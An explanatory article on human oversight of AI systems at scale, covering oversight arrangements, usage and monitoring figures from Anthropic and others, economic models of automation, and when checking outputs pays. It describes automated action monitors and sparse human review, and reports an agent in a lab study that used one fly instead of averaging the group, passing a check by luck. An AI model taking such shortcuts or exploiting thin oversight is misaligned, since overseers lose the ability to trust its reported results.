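# Human oversight and autonomous operation of AI at scale

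## Degrees of human involvement in AI work

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to direct an AI system, monitor what it does and correct its mistakes. A firm that uses AI for a few letters a day hardly needs an oversight policy, since whoever asked for a letter will read it. At a million decisions a month, a firm needs a policy and can choose to have people check every decision, have a few people monitor the system as a whole, or let it run unattended.

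The choice matters more now that many of these systems are agents, which take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with software tools. Definitions of an agent vary, so counts of agents do too. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of companies by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), asked more narrowly about systems that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow by themselves. People have long handed over the performance of a task to machines, but with an agent they also hand over the judgement about how to do it, which is the important change for oversight. Passi and Singh describe this as delegating discretion in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society.

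### One refund request, four arrangements

When a customer tells an online shop that her lamp arrived broken and asks for her 80 dollars back, an AI system can read the message, look up the order and compare the case with the shop's refund rules.

In the most cautious arrangement, a clerk handles the request with the AI's help. The AI summarises the customer's history, notes that the order falls within the 30-day limit and suggests a refund. The clerk can ignore all of this. She decides whether to give the refund and sends the money herself. This is called augmentation, which means using AI to improve a person's own work or judgement while the person still makes the decisions.

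If the shop lets the system make the decision but requires the clerk to approve it, it has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. The system decides on a refund and drafts the reply, but the payment waits until the clerk approves it. The screen can look almost the same as when the system only advises the clerk, with a recommendation and a button. But the clerk can now approve refunds without forming a view of each case, which a clerk using the system as an adviser has to do.

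With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. If a customer writes to request a refund for a lamp, for example, the system issues it within seconds, and a supervisor will probably never see the message. She watches a dashboard showing the number of refunds per hour and their average amount, and can pause the system if lamp refunds triple in an afternoon.

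An AI system operates autonomously when no person approves or watches its individual outputs. If a shop uses such a system to handle refunds, for example, refunds go out at night and on public holidays, and the shop learns about them from its monthly accounts or from customer complaints.

A single system can move between these arrangements within a day. *HERA* (2026) describes an agent that measures quantum devices in a laboratory and has two modes. In one, the agent writes each piece of measurement code and the operator runs it. In the other, the agent runs the code itself once the operator has completed the safety steps and granted autonomy with an agreed phrase. The operator can interrupt a measurement or withdraw autonomy at any time, and the agent must stop and return to the first mode if it detects a possible danger to the device. *HERA* calls the second mode "autonomous", although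 an operator who can intervene this way is a human on the loop.

The degree of human involvement is also separate from how good the system is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes autonomy (the degree to which an agent acts without its user) from capability (how well it performs on tests). Where the law does not settle the matter, an organisation can choose to require human approval for a very capable model's actions or to let a poor model pay out refunds unattended.

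*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve proposals as a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. The paper therefore calls for evidence of how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex. That is plausible, though the company also grants that most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. The rejected plans at least show that users do object when they have a real choice to make.

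### Before, during and after

The four arrangements differ mainly in what a person does during the work, but oversight also happens before and after it. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests agents, divide oversight by time into steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

Steering means setting the goal and the limits beforehand. For the shop, this could be a cap of 100 dollars per refund, a list of excluded goods, and access to only the order database. Its weakness is that somebody has to foresee what could go wrong, and writing down every detail would defeat the purpose of delegating. The biologists argued over how much of the method to write into their instructions. The agent filled gaps in sparse instructions with its own assumptions, but full instructions meant the scientists had already done much of the thinking, so success was weaker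 evidence of the agent's ability.

Monitoring happens during the work, when the raw log of an agent's actions scrolls past too fast for anyone to follow. One of the researchers relied on a simple plot instead. The agent had to classify the leg movements of a walking fly, whose left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the plot did not alternate, something earlier had gone wrong. A well-chosen signal like this is more useful than the full log, but it can miss errors. In the same task, an indexing error could shift every label by one video frame and leave the plot looking fine. Similarly, the refund supervisor's dashboard looks normal if the system pays the wrong customers at the usual rate.

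Auditing means checking work after it is done. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to average the speed of each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By luck, that fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range, and the team discovered the shortcut only when they traced the steps. Tracing steps takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The shop may also learn a great deal from an audit, but only after the money is gone.

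Autonomous operation removes only the middle of this sequence. A shop whose AI issues refunds unattended still has someone who set the refund cap, and it may have an auditor who reviews fifty old cases every month. Passi and Singh argue that placing a person in the loop achieves little unless that person knows the system's limits, can see what it is doing and can redirect it. Their evidence comes from detailed descriptions of one laboratory, so it illustrates how supervision fails but not how often.

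### Why scale changes the choice

Suppose a shop uses AI to handle refunds, and a clerk needs two minutes to approve each one properly. A thousand refunds a day then take about 33 hours of work, which is four or five clerks on eight-hour shifts. A hundred thousand a day take more than 3,300 hours, or over 400 clerks. The shop can expand its AI capacity by running more copies of the same software, at little cost beyond the computing, but it can get more human attention only by paying for more hours. If the number of refunds grows a hundredfold, the shop must hire a hundred times as many clerks or have them review a smaller share of the refunds.

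How much that matters depends on a few quantities. The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, and the catch rate is the share of those wrong outputs that a check finds. If a system handles a thousand refunds a day and gets 4% wrong, and clerks catch three quarters of the errors, ten bad decisions a day go undetected. At a hundred thousand refunds a day and the same rates, a thousand do. Feedback delay is the time between producing an output and learning whether it was right. A customer wrongly refused a refund may complain the same evening, but a fraudster wrongly given one will not, and the shop may discover the loss only at stocktaking. A proxy measure is something countable, such as closed tickets, that stands in for the value an organisation wants. A system can do well on a proxy without providing that value, for example by closing tickets quickly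 because it refunds everybody.

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports, from figures Anthropic released in September 2026, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) for further review each week, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per thousand. If both figures describe the same stream, about one transcript in every one to two million reaches a person this way. The staff who set the agents to work presumably look at results as well. It is unclear from the figures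 whether the 50 transcripts are the ones that most need human review.

Within single jobs, too, reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, according to Vorwerck (2026) in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about its customers. Anthropic's February study found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a software tool) on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. The company says this is probably partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may also come from experienced users, who grant more freedom anyway.

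### How much autonomy people grant today

Human involvement is best measured in software development. At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default, but they could turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop).

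Anthropic concludes that experienced users now watch and step in where they used to approve, which is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The data are consistent with this conclusion but don't prove it. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusual and may have been more trusting from the start. Interruptions are also a rough measure of vigilance. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories. Most stretches of unattended work were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, although the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

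The default has since changed. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began to start new sessions on its main individual and team plans in "auto mode", in which an automated check, rather than the user, passes or blocks each action. In late October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Many users had already switched off permission requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions were starting that way. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer who follows the work in auto mode is on the loop, but engineers at the robotics company Nuro are not when they leave agents running overnight and review the finished pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in the morning.

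People differ a great deal in how much autonomy they give AI agents. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers rated this autonomy on a five-point scale. For testing, 53% gave one of the two highest ratings, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. The ratings varied much more between developers than between activities, so two colleagues may well give an agent quite different amounts of freedom on the same task, whatever their employer's policy.

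These findings may not apply to refunds or insurance claims. Programmers can test code and undo a change, and they were the earliest users of agents. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from business customers and other developers who build on its models, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. In that sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude also made these classifications, and it could not see any later review in a customer's own systems.

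For products outside coding, the evidence is a list of features, which is weaker than a record of use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates 30 agents on a scale from L1, the least autonomy, to L5. Chat assistants that wait for the next message are at L1 to L3, and agents that operate a web browser are at L4 or L5 and give users little chance to step in midway. Six of the 30, all tools for building business agents, can produce agents that start when an email arrives or a database changes and finish with nobody involved. Businesses can already buy these tools to run a refund desk unattended, for example. The index found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30.

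Anthropic reports that it delegates much of its own research to AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind the company's September 2026 index. The scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic compiled these figures from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models did the rating. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk in having AI evaluate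 AI-generated work. The amount of supervision can also vary widely, since a supervising researcher might read every result or only glance at a summary.

Most companies are at an earlier stage. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Of those at organisations with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Only 37% of respondents said AI of any kind had affected their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025, even though 80% said it had made them personally more productive. These figures are self-reported, and an organisation could be scaling agents while a person still checks every decision. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that respondents who saw large gains from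 AI were more likely to say their organisation had worked out when an output needs human validation. However, that group included just 92 people, and well-run firms may be better both at benefiting from AI and at deciding when to check its output.

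## The case for unsupervised systems and the case for supporting human judgement

Supporters of unsupervised AI give the example of a growing refund shop that would have to keep hiring clerks to approve its system's decisions. Without the approval step, the system could grow as fast as the firm can rent computers, rather than only as fast as it can recruit approvers. Supporters of augmentation mostly accept this, but they doubt that the extra output is as valuable as it looks, and they ask who would benefit from it.

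### Growth without supervisors

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) quotes two descriptions of what autonomous AI could offer. Waisberg and Hudek wrote in 2021 that an expert can speak at only one seminar at a time, but a firm that puts her knowledge into an AI can run any number of copies at once. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described in 2024 an AI that does tasks lasting "hours, days, or weeks" "in the way a smart employee would". This AI would ask for clarification when it needed to, so someone would still have to be available to answer.

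*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI tried to develop software this way. Over five months, the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote every line of an internal product, including its tests and documentation. Lopopolo sums up the division of labour as "Humans steer. Agents execute." The team estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. Because the agents proposed changes faster than people could read them, the team let changes through with few blocking checks, reasoning that waiting for a reviewer would delay them more than fixing a mistake afterwards. This reasoning suits software, where a team can usually reverse a bad change quickly, better than it suits refunds, where a shop can't easily recover money from a fraudster. The tenfold saving is also the team's own estimate, based on a product with only internal users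 and a group of outside testers.

Competition may push firms to drop human approval. If clerks cost 30 dollars an hour, two minutes of approval add a dollar to the cost of each refund. A rival that drops approvals saves that dollar and can lower its prices, which puts pressure on every shop that keeps its clerks. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) consider this pressure a danger, but they expect the use of unverified systems to become "privately rational" for individual firms. The argument assumes that the errors clerks would have caught cost the rival less than a dollar per refund handled. If they cost more, the rival is worse off than the shops that keep their clerks. The argument would be wrong for any market in which firms that keep approvals hold their share for years against firms that don't.

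Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, goes further. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the decision between agents and assistive tools "a false choice". They write that "autonomous agents that fully substitute for human labor will inevitably be created" because such agents will be useful in ways that tools cannot match. On this view, a firm can only speed up the change or wait for others to make it. Fortune reported that all three founders came from the research group Epoch AI, so they know the trends in AI well, but their business also benefits if other firms believe the forecast.

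Drago rejects this determinism in *Technocalvinism* and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate AI, that one way to choose is through measurement. Most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, compare an AI working alone with a person working alone, so a developer who wants a high score builds a replacement for the person. Kulveit and colleagues would rather measure how much better people do with the AI than without it. They concede that tests with human participants are slower and more expensive, which is a large disadvantage when new models come out every few weeks.

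They also cite Anthropic's index of how people use its models, in which an automatic classifier counted 52% of tasks as augmenting a person's work in the 2026 edition, up from 47% in 2025. This runs against Mechanize's position, but the index covers only one company's users, and Mechanize's forecast of what will "inevitably" happen gives no date by which it could be proved wrong. The claim that agents provide value that tools cannot is easier to test. It would be false if firms that gave their staff AI tools kept matching the costs and output of firms that ran the same models unattended.

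### What changes when AI may work alone

Ide and Talamàs compare the two arrangements in a mathematical model of a knowledge economy. Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1. Each job involves a problem whose difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A person solves it if her knowledge exceeds the difficulty, so someone with z = 0.6 solves 60% of problems on her own. Only solved problems produce output, one unit each.

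People who get stuck can ask somebody more knowledgeable, whom Ide and Talamàs call a solver. Each question takes up a fraction h of the time that a job takes, whether or not the solver knows the answer. The number of workers with knowledge z that one solver can support is

n(z) = 1 / (h × (1 − z)).

Suppose h is one half and each worker solves 60% of their problems. They pass the other 40% to a solver, who can support five workers. If she can solve 90% of problems, the six people together produce 4.5 units, compared with 3.9 if each worked alone. So before AI arrives, the most knowledgeable people handle the problems others can't solve, and everyone else does routine work.

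Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, all with the same level of knowledge, and assume enough computing power that agents always outnumber the people they could be paired with. If AI is allowed to work alone, an agent can do whatever a person of equal knowledge can. It can take on jobs, pass the problems it can't solve to a human solver, or act as the solver for human workers. One of their examples is Salesforce's Agentforce, which finds potential customers, contacts them and books meetings. If AI is only allowed to assist, it can answer workers' questions but cannot take on a job itself, like software that suggests replies to call-centre staff.

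Total output is higher when AI is allowed to work alone. In the assist-only economy, some computers stand idle because there are too few people to advise, and lifting the restriction puts them to work. But different people benefit in each case. The table shows wages calculated from the model's equations for the example in Ide and Talamàs's graphs, where every level of knowledge is equally common and h is one half. A wage of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

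| Arrangement | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| AI that solves 42.5% of problems and may work alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| The same AI, only assisting | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| AI that solves 85% of problems and may work alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| The same AI, only assisting | 0.85 | 1.24 |

If the weaker AI can work alone, it lowers the bottom wage by about a quarter. It competes with people for routine jobs, and the best solvers leave their human teams to support AI agents, so the remaining workers must ask less knowledgeable colleagues for help. The stronger AI helps the least knowledgeable people somewhat even when it works alone, because it also gives them cheap help. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases because they can apply their expertise to the problems of a cheap AI workforce.

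Restricting AI to advice reverses this. Idle computers cost nothing to rent, so workers keep the full value of the help they get, and the strong assistant more than doubles the lowest wage. People at the top lose their cheap workforce and have to compete with the AI to give advice.

The formula for n(z) also softens the claim that supervisors hold back growth. One human solver can support three or four agents that each solve 42.5% of problems, or about 13 agents that each solve 85%. If people see only the cases that the AI passes on, each person can handle more agents as the AI improves.

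That works only if the AI can detect when it is stuck, and in this model it always can. A failed job produces no output and does no damage, so nobody has to check finished work for wrong answers. A real refund system can pay a fraudster without detecting a problem, which is worse than producing nothing. The model's result on output depends on leaving such errors out. With enough costly errors, an economy of assistants could produce more than an economy of unsupervised agents.

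The wage results also depend on there being more profitable work than people and machines together can do. Ide and Talamàs find that if computing is so plentiful that the work runs out, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed. If the AI can solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people are worse off than they were without it.

Some evidence supports both of the model's predictions about wages. Studies of AI assistants in call centres, writing and programming have mostly found the largest gains among the least skilled workers, as the model predicts for AI that only assists. Ide and Talamàs cite work by Berger and colleagues, which found that advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while those for executives rose. A weak AI that works alone would cause this pattern. But interest rates were also rising, and employers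 who expect a slowdown often cut junior hiring first, so this evidence is weaker than the studies of assistants.

### Bargaining power and new work

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that workers could lose bargaining power as well as wages. A clerk who can recognise a fraudulent refund request can ask for more pay or object to a bad policy, because the shop needs her knowledge and cannot take it from her. Once a system has learned to recognise these requests, the shop owns that knowledge and can copy it. A government could still tax the owners of such systems and share out the money, but the people who depended on those payments would have little leverage if the owners later wanted to change the terms. The trap Brynjolfsson describes is a society in which these people can no longer improve their position.

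In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) asks whether anybody would miss us if we all decided not to go to work. As long as some necessary tasks need people, an extra unit of labour adds α × Y / l to the economy, where Y is total output, l is the amount of labour in the worker's group and α is the weight of the tasks that group performs. The value of a worker's labour therefore grows with total output, even if machines produce most of it. If AI can do every task, α falls to zero and a worker adds only what it would have cost to have a computer do the job, an amount that stays the same however rich the economy becomes.

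Autor also distinguishes automation that removes the need for expertise, as in ride-hailing, from collaboration that removes supporting tasks and leaves the expertise in place, as in accounting. By this standard, a system with a human in the loop can be closer to automation than to collaboration. A clerk who approves refunds by pressing a button still has a job, but the shop may no longer need her to know much about refunds.

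Brynjolfsson also believes that augmentation creates more value in the long run. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines to do all the work of his time, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but they would still have relied on ancient medicine and horse-drawn carts. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and he cites an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Similarly, he argues that replacing bookshop cashiers with robots would have lowered costs a little, whereas Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

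These examples are a good argument for redesigning work instead of copying existing jobs. They are a weaker argument for keeping people involved, since a firm could also use unsupervised systems to offer something new. Brynjolfsson assumes that new kinds of work will continue to need people, and he admits that the past is no guarantee of this. He also relies on a 2018 study that found no occupation, out of 950, in which machine learning could do every task, but that study is a poor guide to the agents of 2026. His argument would fail if AI took over new occupations about as fast as they appeared. Economists could test this by checking in ten years whether people still hold the jobs created since 2022.

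### Automation that saves little

Brynjolfsson thinks firms have too much reason to automate, partly because of taxes. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a firm without employees pays no payroll tax. Suppose a clerk's time costs the refund shop $1.00 per case plus $0.08 in payroll tax, and a machine can do the same work for $1.05. The shop saves $0.03 per case by switching. But the tax was only a transfer to the government, so the machine uses $0.05 more in real resources per case than the clerk did.

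According to Kulveit and colleagues' summary of work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, automation takes existing tasks away from workers, while innovation that creates new tasks gives them other work. If too much innovation goes towards replacing people, both wages and productivity growth can suffer.

How workers fare depends largely on how much money the machine saves. Suppose clerks handle a million refunds for a million dollars and a machine can do it for 950,000. The clerks lose a million dollars' worth of work, and the shop or its customers have only 50,000 dollars more to spend on other things. A machine that does the job for 50,000 dollars takes away just as much work, but it frees 950,000 dollars, and some of that spending creates jobs elsewhere. Clerks therefore have more to fear from a machine that saves little than from one that saves a lot. Ide and Talamàs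 note that Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe an effect that helps the clerks, which is that lower wages encourage firms to invent new tasks for people.

This counts only against autonomous systems that are barely cheaper than people once a firm has included all the costs. An AI refund system is cheap to run, so whether it saves much depends mainly on the cost of its mistakes and of oversight. Having a clerk approve every refund can wipe out most of the savings if approval takes nearly as long as the old job did.

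The argument would be wrong for a particular use if the savings stayed large after the firm had paid for errors and supervision. It would be wrong for the whole economy if productivity rose quickly in the industries that automated most and the workers they let go found jobs at similar wages. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of respondents reporting an effect on earnings barely changed in a year. This is compatible with small savings so far, but the survey doesn't separate firms that used AI to replace people from firms that used it to assist them.

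### Whether better tools make judgement more valuable

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, think that better AI may make people more worth keeping. Their title comes from Steve Jobs, who called the computer a bicycle for our minds. In the simplest version of their model, a person improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round she sees something worth improving with probability γ, and if she sees nothing the work is finished. Each improvement brings a net benefit M, which is its value minus the cost of her effort. The expected value of the whole process is

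V = γM / (1 − γ).

Agrawal and colleagues call γ opportunity judgement. A better tool raises M, because the person gets more done with less effort, and the gain is much larger for someone with better judgement. If M rises from 1 to 2, a designer who finds an improvement half the time gains 1 unit, while a designer who finds one 90% of the time gains 9. Skill in carrying out the work, such as drawing or calculating, becomes less valuable because the tool supplies it.

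They treat payoff judgement, which is knowing what to do with a result, separately. A doctor uses it to choose a treatment after a diagnosis. A tool usually makes payoff judgement more valuable too. But people put in less effort when they have a tool, and if their effort drops so much that their results are right less often than before, the tool is worth less to a doctor with good payoff judgement than to one without it.

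An unattended system has to rely on judgement that people built into it beforehand. Suppose this makes it 10% worse at finding improvements, so that it finds one 81% of the time where a person would find one 90% of the time. The value of the process then falls by more than half, from 9M to about 4.3M, because each miss ends the work and loses all the improvements that would have followed. The system can make up for this by being cheaper or more reliable at the work itself. But every better tool also raises what a person can achieve with it, and so raises the standard the unattended system has to meet. Agrawal and colleagues call this a paradox, since advances in AI could lead to less automation. They mention that the number of people working in retail banking grew after cash machines arrived, and that AT&T took nearly a hundred years to fully automate its telephone switching.

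The paradox depends on the tool improving while the unattended system does not, but a firm can put the same new model into both. If a new model raised the unattended system's chance of finding an improvement from 81% to 89%, the value would rise to about 8.1M, and lower running costs might easily cover the remaining gap. Telephone exchanges and cash machines are weak precedents because they could not acquire judgement in this way.

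Agrawal and colleagues' bicycles model also leads to a different forecast about inequality from Ide and Talamàs's model. In the bicycles model, early tools narrow the gap between workers by making up for weak skills, but later tools can widen it again by rewarding good judgement. In Ide and Talamàs's example, an assistant that cannot work alone keeps narrowing the gap as it improves. Firms that have given all their staff the same assistant for several years could test these forecasts by comparing their best and worst performers after each upgrade.

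Catalini and colleagues reply to the bicycles model. They expect agents that plan, act and learn to take over the judgement that such models reserve for people. They think the human capacity to check whether an agent did the right thing, and whether anyone should rely on the result, will remain scarce. They note that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can check in seconds. Users can't quickly check the work of an agent that spends weeks on something whose faults take years to appear. Their formal model treats this as a race between the falling cost of automation and the cost of checking.

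The two sides are closer than they seem. When Agrawal and colleagues apply their model to writing, payoff judgement includes reading a draft and deciding whether it does its job, which is very similar to checking. The two sides disagree mainly about opportunity judgement, or who decides what is worth doing. Anthropic's ratings of its own research give each side some support. The share of work that AI leads rose steeply during 2026, so AI is quickly taking over a good deal of judgement, but none of the work had reached the level at which AI also finds the problem. Much of that work is programming, where an agent can test what it has done. In fields without such tests, agents may well acquire judgement more slowly.

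A better test would give unfamiliar cases to an unattended agent and to a person using the same model, and repeat this with each new generation. If the person kept doing clearly better, Agrawal and colleagues would be right that human judgement remains valuable. If that advantage disappeared, Catalini and colleagues would be right about judgement, though they could still be wrong about checking. They assume that checking will remain slow and expensive because it depends on human time, which would be false if AI checkers could reliably catch agents' errors. They doubt this, because two AI systems can share blind spots.

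Catalini and colleagues also worry about who will check AI's work in the future. People learn to recognise bad work by doing routine tasks themselves, and firms are now giving those tasks to AI. Senior staff add to the problem when they turn their experience into training data for the systems that will replace them. Autor lists as an open question whether people can acquire judgement without doing the routine tasks.

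If they cannot, the shortage could be costly even for firms that use AI only to assist their staff. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model such an economy in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* and find that productivity depends heavily on tasks that few people can do, because these limit output from all the others. In a companion model, a larger supply of people with AI expertise increases the gains from better AI and reduces AI's effect on wage inequality. A shop that gives all its junior refund work to AI saves on wages now, but in ten years it may have nobody who can tell whether the refunds are right.

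## When checking an AI output is worth its cost

In the refund shop, each approval costs a dollar of a clerk's time. This is the shop's verification cost, meaning the skilled time and delay needed to find out whether an output is good. The savings from checking depend on the error rate, the catch rate and how much an error costs. If the system gets 4% of refunds wrong, clerks catch three quarters of the errors and each error costs the full $80, the average approval saves 0.04 × 0.75 × $80 = $2.40. That is more than the dollar it costs, so at these rates the shop should keep its clerks.

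More generally, checking an output pays when

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of a check.

Checking can stop being worth its cost when the model improves. If the model gets only 1% of refunds wrong, an approval saves 60 cents, and the shop should stop paying a dollar for it. But if the shop then raises the refund cap or gives the system harder cases, checking could become worthwhile again.

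The loss in this rule is the firm's own, which can be much smaller than the harm to outsiders. A shop that wrongly refuses a refund keeps the customer's $80, so under this rule it has little reason to look for such errors.

### Choosing which outputs to check

Suppose a firm produces a million AI outputs a year and 2% of them are wrong. A check costs $10 and catches 70% of errors, and every error that gets through costs $500. The average check saves 0.02 × 0.7 × $500 = $7, less than its $10 cost. Without checks, the firm loses $10 million on 20,000 errors. With full checking, it pays $10 million for the checks and still loses $3 million on the 6,000 errors they miss, for a total of $13 million.

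The firm can do better if it can tell which outputs are risky. Suppose it ranks them, and the riskiest tenth contains 60% of the errors. Within that tenth, 12% of outputs are wrong and a check saves $42 on average. Among the rest, fewer than 1% are wrong and a check saves about $3. Checking only the riskiest tenth costs $1 million and leaves 11,600 errors, which bring the total cost to $6.8 million.

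| What the firm checks | Cost of checks | Errors that get through | Total cost at $500 per error | Total cost at $5,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 20,000 | $10 million | $100 million |
| Everything | $10 million | 6,000 | $13 million | $40 million |
| The riskiest 10%, with 60% of the errors | $1 million | 11,600 | $6.8 million | $59 million |
| 10% chosen no better than by chance | $1 million | 18,600 | $10.3 million | $94 million |

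If an error costs $5,000, full checking becomes the cheapest option, because checking even a safer output saves about $31. With this ranking, the firm should check nothing if an error costs less than about $120 and everything if it costs more than about $1,600. In between, it should check only the riskiest tenth.

The harm from a worthless ranking depends on how much each error costs. At $500 per error, the firm would be slightly better off without any checks. The checks pay for themselves only if the ranking puts more than a seventh of the errors in the top tenth. At $5,000 per error, checking everything would leave the firm $54 million better off, even though the scheme looks like a success because its checks save $7 million and cost $1 million.

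If a firm ranks outputs by the AI's stated confidence, the ranking can miss errors the AI is confident about. Fraudsters can also learn which refund requests get checked and send ones that probably won't be. To find out whether its ranking works, the firm can check a random sample of the outputs it would otherwise skip. Checking 2,000 of them costs $20,000 and should turn up about 12 errors if the ranking is as good as the firm believes, or about 28 if it is no better than random.

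An average loss can also be misleading. Suppose one error in a thousand costs $400,000 and the others cost $100 each. The average is still about $500, but 20 of the 20,000 errors account for $8 million of the $10 million. The firm should then rank outputs by how much an error could cost as well as how likely it is. A shop might have a person review every refund above $1,000, even if the system rarely gets these wrong.

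The simple rule also leaves out the cost of redoing good outputs that checkers wrongly reject. If checkers reject 2% of good outputs and redoing each one costs $20, checking everything costs another $392,000, while checking only the riskiest tenth adds about $35,000. These costs don't change the answer here, but they can where checkers reject more good outputs or redoing the work is more expensive.

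### Jobs with many steps

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a ten-step job correctly only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), and a 50-step job only about 36% of the time. To complete the ten-step job correctly 98% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

This calculation assumes that a single wrong step ruins the job and that errors at different steps are independent. If confusing cases cause errors at several steps, the errors fall on fewer jobs and more than 82% of jobs succeed. An agent may also notice an early mistake and fix it. But a mistake can also make later ones more likely, which matters if each does separate damage.

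A check costs the firm $10, and an uncaught error costs it $500. Checking a single step saves only $7 on average, which is less than the check costs. Checking the finished job saves about $64, because 18% of finished jobs contain an error. The firm should therefore check only the finished job, provided that errors are as easy to find then as they are at each step.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build a theory of automation on this kind of saving. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. She could give the AI the middle three steps as one assignment and check only the report. They call such a run of adjacent steps a chain.

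In their model, a person can do a step by hand or ask the AI to do it. Each AI attempt takes t minutes of the person's time, for writing the request and checking the output, and succeeds with probability q. She repeats it until it succeeds, so the expected time is t / q. For a chain, she checks only the last step, and the expected time is

t(last step) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

Adding a step to a chain lowers the chain's chance of success but doesn't add another check. Demirer and colleagues illustrate the effect with a three-step example, in which the times can be read as minutes.

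| Step | Time by hand | Person's time per AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI on this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm considers each step separately, a person should do steps 1 and 2 and the AI should do step 3, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three and a person checks only the final output, the expected time falls to 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. It is faster to give the AI step 2 as well, even though it usually fails at that step and a person would need only about half as long. Step 1 takes a person 25 minutes either to do or to check, and having the AI continue through step 2 avoids both. Without step 1, the firm would leave step 2 to a person.

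The saving depends on a perfect final check. In the model, the person always recognises a failed chain, and a failure only means another attempt. If she caught only 70% of failures, she would finish in about 8 minutes instead of 15.6, because she would accept bad work sooner, and about 47% of the results she accepted would be wrong. If people did steps 1 and 2 without mistakes and the AI did only step 3, about 3% of the results accepted after the same check would be wrong. A firm that measured only time would count the arrangement with more errors as a success.

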